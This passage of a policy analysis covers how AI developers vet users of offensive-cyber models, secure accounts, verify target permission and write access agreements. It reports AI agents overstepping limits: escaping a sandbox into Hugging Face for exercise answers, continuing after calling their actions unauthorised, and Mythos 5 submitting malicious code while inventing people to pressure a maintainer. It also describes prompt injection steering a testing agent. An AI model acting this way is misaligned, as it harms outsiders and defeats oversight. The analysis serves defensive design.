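Once Anthropic approves an organisation, the organisation chooses who gets access. The Red Team tier allows up to 75 users and the Specialized tier up to 25, and in both the organisation can add only people on the team named in its application. Every administrator of the organisation's account on Claude Console, the product for software developers, counts towards the limit. If the organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. Defense Access has no default limit.

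Anthropic's instructions describe a photo identity check for the person applying but none for the rest of the team. In a full Red Team organisation, up to 74 people may therefore be using the model with only their employer vouching for them. OpenAI also lets organisations decide which users, groups and projects get Daybreak, with access initially off. Relying on the organisation is reasonable for a bank that already vets its staff, but a new firm with two certified testers may not vet anyone.

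### An illustrative screening example

Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. A check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. The developer admits 10 malicious users and turns away 495 honest applicants. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the result depends on who applies:

| Malicious applicants out of 10,000 | Malicious users admitted | Honest applicants rejected | Malicious share of those admitted | Honest share of those rejected |
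|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | about 500 | 0.01% | 98% |
| 100 | 10 | 495 | 0.11% | 85% |
| 500 | 50 | 475 | 0.55% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 400 | 2.6% | 18% |

The number of malicious people admitted rises in proportion to the number who apply, while the number of honest people rejected hardly changes. When malicious applicants are rare, nearly everyone the check rejects is honest, so a rejection is weak evidence that someone is malicious, and the developer should offer an easy way to appeal. When one applicant in five is malicious, most rejections are correct, but the check still admits 200 malicious applicants.

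The same result can be put as a formula. If d is the share of malicious applicants that the check stops and r is the share of honest applicants that it rejects, then

odds of malice after the check = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − r)

Here the multiplier is 0.10 / 0.95, so passing the check cuts the odds that an applicant is malicious by a factor of 9.5. In the earlier example of a model that adds a fifth of the harm, the developer could accept up to about a 1% chance of misuse. With this check, the average admitted applicant would fall below that limit if fewer than about 9% of applicants were malicious.

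Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. If everyone who failed tried once more, and each attempt were independent, the number of honest applicants shut out would fall from 495 to about 25, and the number of malicious applicants admitted would rise from 10 to 19. After seven attempts, 52 of the 100 malicious applicants would have been admitted. A developer should therefore allow retries but keep a record of earlier failures and check each new application more closely. Real attempts aren't independent. A researcher with an unusual identity document, for example, may fail for the same reason every time.

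The example also treats all malicious applicants as alike. In practice the check probably stops the careless ones and misses the best prepared, who may have a real company and history of security work. Stopping 90% of malicious applicants may therefore prevent much less than 90% of the harm. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, says that asking for identification and professional details won't prevent all misuse, and describes this step as an addition to the other safeguards.

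### Why approved accounts attract thieves

Someone who can't pass the check can steal the account of someone who has passed it. The thief then gets the looser safeguards, and the developer's records attribute the thief's activity to the victim.

Stolen AI accounts are already traded. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reports on an analysis by the identity company Okta of stolen data that appeared on Telegram on 2 August. Infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords and other secrets, had taken the data from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. It included session tokens, which keep a user logged in after the password check. A thief who copies a valid token can often continue the session without a password or a second login step. Okta found 1,843 unexpired login tokens of the kinds it examined and 24 working API keys, the codes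 that programs use to reach a model. These came from many sorts of accounts, and very few or none may have had special cyber access.

Attackers can also gain access to AI models with stolen keys to cloud accounts. *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack* (Ahmed, 2026) describes attackers who found a leaked administrator key for an Amazon cloud account, used it to subscribe to AI models and left the owner with the charges.

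A hardware security key is a small device that the user plugs in or taps to log in. It defeats phishing because it responds only to the genuine site, so a fake login page collects nothing that works elsewhere. OpenAI requires individuals to use a key whose secret can't leave the device, and checks the model of key when the user registers it. A passkey (a login credential that replaces the password) doesn't qualify if it is stored on a phone or in a password manager. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* argues that such keys make stolen accounts harder and more expensive to resell. The alliance is an industry body that promotes the standard behind these keys, so it has an interest in the claim, but the reasoning is sound.

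A hardware key doesn't stop a thief from using a session token stolen after login. To reduce that risk, OpenAI shortens sessions for these users and alerts them to new logins, according to its *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026). An IP allowlist, which accepts traffic only from listed network addresses, blocks a thief who tries the token from elsewhere, but not one already inside the company's network. Managed devices, which the employer configures and monitors, make it harder for an infostealer to infect the computer.

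For programs, the best protection is to have no lasting key to steal. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes how a customer's program presents a signed token from an identity service the customer already runs. Anthropic checks the token against the customer's rules and returns an access token that expires within minutes. By comparison, a thief who copies a seven-day key at a random moment has an average of three and a half days to use it. GPT‑6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours to break into Zero Energy, so the thief would have time for about five such attacks.

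Single sign-on sends employees through their employer's own login system. When somebody leaves and the employer closes their account, they can no longer log in to the AI model either. The programmes combine these protections differently:

| Access | Login | Keys and network | Devices and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Multi-factor login | API keys replaced at least every seven days | – |
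| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant login from company-domain accounts | API key rules below; controls on outbound connections | Devices under the organisation's control; background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | As Red Team, plus single sign-on | As Red Team | As Red Team, plus managed devices with malware protection |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue for individuals | Hardware key; no password login | – | – |
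| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Single sign-on | IP allowlist by default for API use of GPT‑6 Cyber | – |

For its upper tiers, Anthropic tells organisations in its application checklist to replace API keys at least every seven days, but in its set-up instructions it tells them to turn keys off. The rules are compatible if the first applies to the organisation's keys in general and the second only to workspaces with cyber access, but Anthropic doesn't say so. It refers applicants to a separate article, *CVP Security Requirements*, for the details of each tier. An applicant should plan to work without keys, because a workspace stays inactive until it meets the requirements.

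Login requirements have tightened in steps. OpenAI announced in April that individuals using its most permissive cyber models would need Advanced Account Security, its package of stricter login settings, from 1 June. It then set a 1 September deadline for hardware keys, which it later moved to 1 October. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login for Defense Access and will no longer allow long-lived API keys there. Organisations that joined under the older programme keep their existing terms for their current access.

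Stronger protection makes honest users' mistakes more serious. An individual on OpenAI's scheme who loses every login method must use a saved recovery key and then wait 48 hours. Without the key, the account may be gone for good, since support staff can't reset it. An individual who stops meeting the hardware-key rule can lose access and has to repeat the identity check. But if support staff could reset accounts over the phone, impostors could take advantage of that too.

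Anthropic also takes much of this on trust. Its Console can detect whether a workspace still allows API keys, but Anthropic relies on firms to attest that they check their employees' backgrounds, and a dishonest firm would say the same.

### Developer checks and independent accreditation

Developers could hand more of this verification to an independent body, which would assess testers once and issue a credential that every developer accepts. Anthropic already does part of this by accepting CREST, CHECK and FedRAMP credentials, though it still makes the access decision itself.

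Accreditation has advantages over vetting by developers. A tester who wants to use both Claude and GPT must now apply twice, under different rules. An accreditor can inspect a firm's methods and interview its staff, which a developer with a two-day target can't do. It can also hear complaints and remove a firm that misbehaves, so that the firm loses access everywhere at once. Developers also have a conflict of interest, because they approve their own paying customers and sometimes refuse competitors. Applicants rejected by OpenAI may never learn why.

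Existing accreditations mostly certify that a firm tests competently and handles client data properly. None of the credentials on Anthropic's list was created to judge who should have access to a powerful AI model. They also cost money and take time to obtain, which favours large firms, and some are tied to one country. An independent researcher may do excellent work without belonging to any accreditation scheme. If several developers rely on the same credential, a malicious firm that deceived the accreditor would gain access to all of their models.

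The developer also sees things that an accreditor doesn't, such as a login from a new country or a sudden change in the requests. It seems best for independent bodies to vouch for competence and conduct, with a cheaper route for individuals, and for developers to protect the accounts, monitor their use and keep the power to suspend them. Developers should also have to explain refusals, at least in general terms, or the accreditation will have little value.

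### Insiders and changes of intent

Identity checks can't detect a real person who uses real access for the wrong purpose. In April, a small group in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used this access and information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was. The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

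David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". The arithmetic supports this if, for example, one approved person in a thousand would misuse access or share it. The chance that a group includes at least one such person is then about 2.5% with 25 users, 7% with 75 and 86% with 2,000. Limiting the number of users therefore reduces the risk within each organisation, but at that rate a hundred organisations with 75 users each would almost certainly include somebody who misuses or shares access.

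People's circumstances can also change after they pass verification. An employee may fall into debt or come under pressure from a government, and a respectable firm may get a new owner. Repeating the identity check every year would catch an expired passport and perhaps the new owner, but not the debt or the pressure. New background checks might reveal some of these changes, but most will first show up in how the person uses the model.

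## Verifying that the target may be tested

A user who has passed every identity check may still have no right to attack a particular system. Permission covers a specific tester, target and set of dates, and an honest tester can get any of these wrong. An accredited firm may mistype one digit of a network address, or a client may order a test of a website that it sold last year. In either case, the firm then attacks somebody else's system.

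### What each kind of evidence proves

A tester can support a claim of permission in several ways. A developer could check all of them, but each leaves something open:

| Evidence | How a developer could check it | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a domain | Ask the user to publish a secret code in the domain's settings or on its website | The user can change the domain or the site | Who owns the machines behind each name |
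| Control of a code repository | Ask an administrator of the repository to add a code | The user can change the software | Whether the user may attack live systems that run it |
| Control of a cloud account | Ask the user to run a command in the account | The user controls the account | Whether other people's data or services are inside it |
| Signed authorisation | Contact the owner directly | A named person agreed to listed targets, methods and dates | Whether that person had the authority to agree |
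| Published bug bounty policy | Read the policy | The owner invites tests that follow its rules | Whether this test follows them |
| Ownership of the source code | Check the licence or the copyright holder | The user may examine and attack a private copy | Whether the user may attack anyone else's copy |

Publishing a code on a website shows control of the site but not ownership, because an attacker who has already broken in can publish the code too. The developer should therefore also compare the site's registered owner with the organisation named in the application.

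Control of a domain does not extend to every machine its names lead to, because some may belong to suppliers that run services such as payroll or login pages. Similarly, anyone may download an open-source program and attack a copy on their own computer, but that gives them no right to attack the organisations that use the program or the people who maintain it.

Independent researchers rarely have a contract with the target's owner, but a bug bounty policy can show that they have permission to test. The owner publishes the policy, so the AI developer can read it without relying on the researcher. Many policies exclude suppliers' systems and forbid overloading a service or deceiving staff, and some restrict automated scanning. The owner can also change the policy at any time, so a tester should save a dated copy and check for changes before each run.

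A signed authorisation is the most useful evidence for a penetration test because it can name exact targets and dates, but it is also easy to forge. A developer checking one should find the owner's contact details independently, because a forged letter may list the forger's own phone number.

### The user's word

Ticking a box to confirm permission to test the target gives the developer a statement from the user, but no evidence. The statement may prompt an honest user to check the contract, and it gives the developer clear grounds to close the account if the statement turns out to be false. But a dishonest user will tick the box just as readily, so verification requires evidence that the developer can check without trusting the user.

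Both large access programmes rely mainly on statements to establish that an individual target may be tested. OpenAI verifies the organisation, then tells it to test only systems that it owns or has explicit authorisation to assess. Its onboarding guide does not describe a check of each target, but it advises customers to start with a narrow one, such as a single code repository, and to name who will run the work and who will review it. In-house red teams that apply to Anthropic confirm only that their general practice is to get each test approved, so Anthropic depends on them to do so for each new target.

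Verifying the target is hard for a model's developer, who usually runs only the model, while the tools that send traffic to the target run on the customer's computers. The developer can read a command that the model writes but can't observe which machine receives it. Private networks also reuse the same internal addresses, so 10.0.0.5 may be a printer at one company and the payroll server at another. Some commercial website scanners do require customers to prove control of a domain before a scan. They can do so because they send the traffic themselves and their targets have public names.

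Developers could still check more than they do. Suppose that each of OpenAI's 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces registered ten new targets a month. If software verified 90% of them and a person spent 20 minutes on each of the others, the manual checks would take about 670 hours a month, or roughly four full-time employees. That seems affordable for the offensive tiers. These checks wouldn't stop a user from registering one target and attacking another, but they would catch honest mistakes. A user who lied would also have to create false evidence that investigators could later find.

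### Writing a scope that software can enforce

Once the owner has agreed, somebody has to turn the agreement into limits on the agent. Hanstock, a barrister who advises security companies, points out that human testers rely on judgement for much of this. A person who notices a server struggling will slow down without being told, and will know that the point is proved once they have confirmed a flaw. An agent needs a rate limit, an automatic stop, and a coded rule to stop testing after it confirms a flaw.

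The table below shows what such a scope might contain for a hypothetical test of a group of hospitals:

| Part of the scope | Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | 24 listed addresses and nothing else | A proxy, meaning a program that all the agent's connections must pass through |
| Forbidden methods | No overloading of services, no messages to staff or patients, no changes to medical records | The rate limit, a block on email, and test accounts that can read records but can't change them |
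| Time window | 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., 1–12 February 2027 | The proxy closes and the test accounts expire |
| Rate | 20 requests a second in total | The proxy counts requests |
| Stop conditions | A confirmed flaw, a real patient's record, or a server that takes twice as long as usual to answer | A monitor pauses the agent |
| Human approval | Before the agent runs an exploit on a live system or uses a password that it has found | The tool holds the command until a named person releases it |
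| Outbound connections | The permitted targets, the model itself and a fixed store of testing tools | The proxy, plus a tool store with no internet connection of its own |

The rate limit has to apply to the whole test. An agent may start twenty helpers, and if each stays within a limit of 20 requests a second, the hospitals could receive 400 a second.

Forbidden methods are the hardest part to enforce because a proxy can check where an agent sends a request but not why. The firm can often block what the agent would need to use a method instead. For example, an agent with no route to a mail server can't send phishing emails, whatever its instructions. For methods it can't block this way, the firm has to rely on the instructions and on human approval.

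All these controls should run outside the agent's reach. An agent reads text from the systems it tests, and Hanstock warns that instructions hidden in that text can redirect the agent. A web page might contain a sentence such as "The owner has extended the scope to another network." If the list of permitted addresses is in a proxy that the agent can't edit, that sentence won't change where the agent can connect.

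The owner also needs a way to recognise the authorised agent. Hanstock describes the risk that an attacker could impersonate the agent and break in during what the customer believes is a legitimate test. The testing firm can reduce this risk by giving the hospitals the addresses it will connect from and a phone number that someone answers throughout the test.

### A hospital test that reaches a supplier

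Suppose a testing firm starts work under this scope. The hospital group has proved control of its domain, and its technical director has signed the authorisation. Staff log in through a page under the group's domain name, but the page belongs to a supplier that runs the same login service for 30 other hospital groups.

1. The agent finds a flaw in the appointment website, which is on the list of permitted targets.
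2. After a person approves the exploit, the agent uses the flaw to read a settings file on the same server.
3. The file contains a password for managing accounts on the supplier's login service.
4. The agent tries the password on the supplier's service.
5. The password works, and the agent can list the accounts of all 31 groups.

The agent goes out of scope at step 4. Finding the password is a legitimate and valuable result, but using it means entering a system whose owner hasn't agreed to a test. The proxy should refuse the connection because the supplier's address isn't one of the 24. The approval rule for newly found passwords should also stop the agent before it tries to connect. A looser scope that allowed every name under the hospitals' domain would have let the agent through, because the login page's name is under that domain.

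The firm can't always block the supplier completely, because the agent may need to log in to the hospitals' systems as an ordinary member of staff. A person can log in beforehand with a test account and hand the agent the open session, so that the agent doesn't need to contact the login service.

The firm needs the supplier's consent to go further. The hospital group can't give that consent, but as a customer it is well placed to ask for it. The supplier might offer a separate test copy with invented accounts. If it refuses, the firm can't demonstrate what the password opens, but it still reports the password to the hospitals and the supplier. The hospitals then change it, and the supplier can check its own system to see what the old password would have opened.

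If the proxy fails and the agent lists the accounts, the firm should stop the run and tell both the hospital group and the supplier at once. Nobody should open more records to find out how bad the problem is. The firm should not immediately delete the records it already has, because the supplier may need them to work out which accounts the agent saw. It should store them securely, limit who can read them, and agree a deletion date with the supplier. The supplier and its customers can then decide whether they have to notify anyone.

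Copies of the account list and password may also exist in places a human tester wouldn't have to think about. The list passed through the model, so the model's developer may have it in stored prompts and outputs. The agent may have written the password into its own notes, and a new run that starts from those notes would contain it too, so the firm should restart the agent from a clean state.

OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal security work, so the hospital group's own team could apply to use it for this test, but the hired firm could not. The firm could apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier instead.

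### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents left the scope of two real tests. The first was OpenAI's own evaluation of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in exploiting software. The agents were supposed to work without internet access, but they broke out through OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they looked for answers to the exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol.

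The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July. The agents had reached five customer datasets, a database and internal credentials. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had shipped to users. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

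OpenAI had limited outbound connections, but the agents' isolated machines could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and this service could reach the internet. The agents exploited flaws in that service to send requests outside. For this reason, the tool store in the hospital scope has no internet connection of its own. A designer has to consider what each permitted machine can itself reach, and assume that the agent may take control of that machine.

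The difficulty of the exercises seems to have mattered a great deal. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An agent testing a well-defended network can face much the same situation, since there may be no way in. The scope should state that finding nothing is an acceptable result, and the firm should set a time or cost limit after which the agent stops and reports. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

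Some agents recognised the boundary and crossed it anyway. One noted that the activity was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", then went back to looking for the solution. Another paused over similar doubts until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part. If a scope requires human approval, that approval must therefore arrive through a channel that agents cannot write to.

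OpenAI also now requires staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. That rule is reasonable for a large research run that is expensive to interrupt. In a client's network, it would be safer to pause first and investigate afterwards, because a delay does the tester little harm and an agent can do a lot of damage in half an hour.

### The AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5

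On 28 July, the AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar problem in its own work. It had run a simulated network exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the intended limits in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT‑5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the limits in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

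In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

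AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access so that it could download tools, so unlike OpenAI's agents, it didn't have to break out of anything. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure its full ability. Nobody had told it to leave people on the internet alone, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since in other runs it went outside the scope even though it had everything it needed.

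The activity began on 25 July, three days before AISI's general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic. AISI then stopped the runs within an hour. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of the work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and redesigning the tests.

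Anthropic found four more incidents in evaluations that one of its partners had built. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. To check that the network matches the written scope, the tester can try to reach a harmless outside address from the agent's machine before each run and cancel the run if the connection succeeds.

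### Whether clearer instructions would have been enough

Mythos 5 had no instruction against attacking outsiders. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether a clear instruction would have prevented the incident. They returned to the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of earlier work that it was relying on, inserting up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with simulated responses in place of the real internet.

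With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers separately asked it about the situation, it usually answered correctly that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. They then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%. Testers also normally put the scope in the main instructions, which a model may follow more reliably than a summary. The prohibition helped a lot, but even a 3% failure rate would be too high for a firm that runs hundreds of tests.

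The researchers also found that Mythos 5 often justified treating the maintainer as part of the exercise by arguing that the exercise must have a solution and the other routes looked blocked, so the route through the maintainer must be intended. In a few answers, it cited the maintainer's absence from the list of forbidden targets as evidence. Because no such list can name every uninvolved person on the internet, a scope should list what the agent may touch and forbid everything else.

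In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT‑6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT‑5.5. These numbers are hard to compare. Astra usually wrote in its reasoning that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. The newer Claude models more often suspected a test of their conduct, which may account for some of their improvement.

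GPT‑5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks, because when GPT‑5.5 and Mythos 5 held back, their reasoning showed that the main cause was a practical obstacle, such as a blocked email connection, rather than the scope. This is good evidence for network limits, which stopped agents that might otherwise have gone ahead.

### What authorising the user doesn't settle

Access programmes tend to rely on the assumption that if a developer approves a responsible user, and the user has permission to test a target, the agent will stay within that permission. OpenAI and AISI were among the most responsible users and were entitled to run their tests, but their agents still attacked outsiders.

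The conditions were unusual, because both organisations had removed safeguards that ordinary customers have. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding its public product could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But approved users in the offensive tiers get looser safeguards by design, and they use the models on live networks. A hundredfold reduction also leaves a real risk at scale. If it cut the rate from 10% to 0.1%, a programme with 10,000 runs a month would still have about ten incidents.

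A developer should approve the test environment as well as the user. Anthropic's Red Team rules on outbound connections already cover part of this, while OpenAI's IP allowlist limits where requests to the model come from but not what the agent can connect to. For offensive work, a developer could ask the user for the outbound rules and the result of a test connection, much as it now asks for proof of registration. AISI applies the same principle to its own evaluations, which it says must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

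The audited cyber ranges that Zhuo and colleagues propose would avoid the problem of permission. But AISI's agents were on a cyber range too, so the confinement has to include the network connection. Testing on a range also can't reveal whether a hospital's live systems have a flaw that the simulated copy lacks.

Real attackers do break in through suppliers, so a test strictly limited to the hospital's own systems may miss the easiest way in. The firm may be able to include some suppliers by asking for their consent early, before the agent finds a password, but some will refuse.

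If an agent crosses the boundary, the user's authorisation may not cover what it did. According to Hanstock, UK law is unsettled on whether a customer's permission extends to actions the agent chose itself. The testing firm and its customer can agree by contract which of them pays for the damage, but the contract can't bind the supplier, who didn't sign it.

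## Writing the access agreement

A penetration test with a restricted AI model usually depends on two contracts. In the access agreement, the developer lets the testing firm use the model on certain conditions. In the testing contract, the target's owner lets the firm attack listed systems. For an independent researcher, a bug bounty policy usually replaces the testing contract. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* sets the rules for outsiders who test the company's systems, and excludes tricking staff and taking over other people's accounts.

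Only a system's owner can make it lawful for someone else to enter it, so an AI developer can't give anybody permission to enter a hospital's computers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids finding or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation.

A firm can break either contract while keeping the other. If it uses Daybreak to test a willing client's systems, it breaks OpenAI's rule against serving customers but commits no computer crime. If it has Anthropic's approval to serve clients but attacks a stranger's systems by mistake, that approval does not protect it if the stranger sues.

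### What computer misuse law forbids

The main statutes are the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990. They cover similar conduct:

| Conduct | US Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) | UK Act |
|---|---|---|
| Entering without permission | (a)(2): intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding it, and obtaining information | Section 1: up to 2 years in prison |
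| Entering in order to commit another crime | (a)(4): access with intent to defraud | Section 2: up to 5 years |
| Damaging or disrupting a system | (a)(5): intentional damage, or damage that follows intentional unauthorised access | Section 3: up to 10 years |
| Causing or risking serious damage to people, the economy or national security | Longer sentences under (a)(5) | Section 3ZA: up to 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |
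| Dealing in tools or passwords | (a)(6): trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud | Section 3A: making, supplying or obtaining tools for these offences, up to 2 years |

Under the UK Act, a person's access is unauthorised if they have no right to control that access and no consent from someone who does. The offences in sections 1 to 3ZA also require the person to know this. A tester whose agent unexpectedly goes beyond the agreed systems therefore probably commits none of them. But a tester who sees the agent attacking a supplier and lets it continue can no longer claim not to know that the access is unauthorised.

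Section 3A can apply to someone who supplies a tool believing it will probably help someone commit an offence. That might matter to a tester who hands over an exploit, or to a developer that gives a model to a user it has reason to distrust. A signed statement of lawful purpose is some evidence of what the supplier believed.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of "exceeds authorized access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It held that a police officer who searched a database for an improper reason had not committed a crime under the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, an approved user who uses a model for a forbidden purpose has probably broken a contract with the developer but not committed a computer crime against it. The developer needs clear terms because it may have no other claim against the user.

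### Protection for good-faith research

US researchers have some protection from federal prosecution. In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to test or fix a flaw and designed to avoid harm. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. A researcher gets firmer protection from a bug bounty policy in which the system's owner authorises the work and promises not to sue.

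The UK's Computer Misuse Act has no equivalent defence. In December 2025 Security Minister Dan Jarvis said the government was looking at creating one. According to *Latest News* from the CyberUp Campaign, an industry group that lobbies for reform, Members of Parliament proposed amendments to speed this up but withdrew them in February 2026 after ministers gave assurances. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that the King's Speech in May included the reform in a wider national security bill.

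The plans would help few people, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, which cites people briefed on them. As the plans stood in May, the defence would cover only scans of internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw. They couldn't then confirm that it was real, though owners routinely demand this before they act. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, and about 300 of the nearly 70,000 people in the industry hold it. They would also have to do the tests personally, and the plans didn't address whether an AI agent's work would count. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

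Access agreements don't fill this gap. Anthropic's policy allows security research with the owner's permission or within a bounty programme, but only if the work complies with the law. A British researcher who examines a live system without permission therefore risks both prosecution and the loss of their Anthropic account.

### Purpose, customers and resale

A permitted-purpose clause stops an approved user from moving on to work the developer never considered. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email a customer posted in September, limits the looser safeguards to the uses described in the application. The limit works only if the description is specific. "Security testing" would cover almost anything, while "testing our own payment software before each release" gives a reviewer something to compare with the account's activity.

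The clause also has to define what it forbids. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* supplements its ordinary business contract. The version online in August defines cyber abuse as a list of techniques, including credential theft, evasion and lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to the next). It exempts authorised testing, provided that the work doesn't "enable real-world harm". An honest tester can't be sure of meeting that condition, because an exploit that works on a client's server will also work on anyone else's copy of the same software.

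OpenAI's guide to Daybreak instead defines cyber abuse as "the compromise of the integrity, confidentiality, or availability of an information system", including dual-use work that lacks or exceeds authorisation. This definition is better because a tester can look up the limits of their authorisation in the testing contract. However, a successful authorised test also compromises a system, so the definition should read "unauthorised compromise".

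An internal-use clause keeps the capability away from customers whom the developer hasn't vetted. It also shuts out organisations that hire outside security firms because they are too small to have their own team. Anthropic therefore approves client work separately. A firm needs its own access tier and then approval for each service it offers, so the firm in the hospital example would need Red Team Access and approval as a managed service. The firm must explain who operates the model and what customers receive, name a company officer who signs off, and accept the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. Anthropic can remove a firm that serves customers without this approval. Independent bug bounty work counts as internal use.

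These rules don't fully fit penetration testing. In a managed service, customers are not allowed to see the model's raw output. Hanstock points out that an agent may take a different path each time, so a client may not be able to reproduce a finding from the report. The client might then reasonably ask for the agent's full record, much of which is raw output. The firm should agree with Anthropic beforehand on what evidence it can hand over. Anthropic also describes managed services as work on systems that the customer "owns or operates". A strict reading would exclude a supplier's login service, even if the supplier agreed to the test, unless the supplier also became a customer.

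A ban on resale is meant to stop approved customers from selling access to unapproved users. OpenAI's addendum forbids customers from sharing credentials, and from sharing or selling access to the capabilities without written consent. Anthropic also forbids users from giving access to anyone it has banned. A reseller can hide by passing other people's requests through its own account, so that they look like the work of one busy customer. A user who sells a working exploit has not sold access to the model, so the ban may not cover the sale, and the agreement needs a separate rule about findings.

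### Users, data, notice and inspection

A named-user clause lets a developer trace activity to a person. OpenAI's addendum approves particular user accounts and API keys, and makes the customer responsible for everything done through them. Such a clause is harder to apply when one employee starts an agent that creates twenty helpers. The agreement should require each run to carry the name of the person who started it and a reference to the authorisation for that test. Without these details, the firm may be unable to prove whom a helper was acting for.

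Anthropic requires most programme members to let it keep their prompts and outputs so that it can detect misuse. Organisations with an existing exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use zero data retention for internal work. OpenAI decides on zero data retention separately from Daybreak approval. When a firm tests a client's systems, the retained data may include the client's passwords and unfixed flaws. If the testing contract forbids sharing these with anyone, the firm can't comply with both that contract and the access agreement. Before the test begins, it needs the client's written consent for the developer to store the data.

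OpenAI's addendum requires customers to report immediately if they know or reasonably suspect that someone has misused their access. They must also report changes to the information in their application. Customers owe these reports only to OpenAI, so the testing contract needs to require the firm to tell the system's owner about known or suspected misuse, and the firm should promise to warn any outsider whose system the agent reaches. "Immediately" is also vague, and a limit of, say, 24 hours after first suspicion would be easier to apply. A customer may still not report for fear of losing access or paying damages, so the agreement should promise more lenient treatment for prompt and honest reports of accidents.

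An inspection clause would let the developer ask for the authorisation and records of a particular test. The addendum contains no express right to inspect a customer's systems, though OpenAI may demand "additional documentation or assurances" before it continues access. If firms object that inspection would expose their clients' secrets, an independent assessor bound to confidentiality could read the full file and tell the developer only whether the test had permission and stayed within it.

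### Suspension and the end of access

Suspension is the developer's fastest remedy, and both companies reserve wide powers to use it. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's power is broader because it doesn't first have to find a violation. It may take any action it considers necessary for the safety, security and integrity of its services or its business, including ending access without a refund.

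It makes sense to let a developer suspend an account without notice when it may have been stolen, because the developer needs to act quickly. But a mistaken suspension can also do harm. If a firm is suspended halfway through the hospital test, after its agent has created a test account and opened a connection for later use, the firm may lose the notes that show where these are, and a real attacker could find them first. The agreement should let the firm retrieve its records and clean up without the model, and should require the developer to give a reason for the suspension and a date for an appeal. The testing contract should cover what happens if access ends early, including on a government's orders, as happened with Mythos 5 in June.

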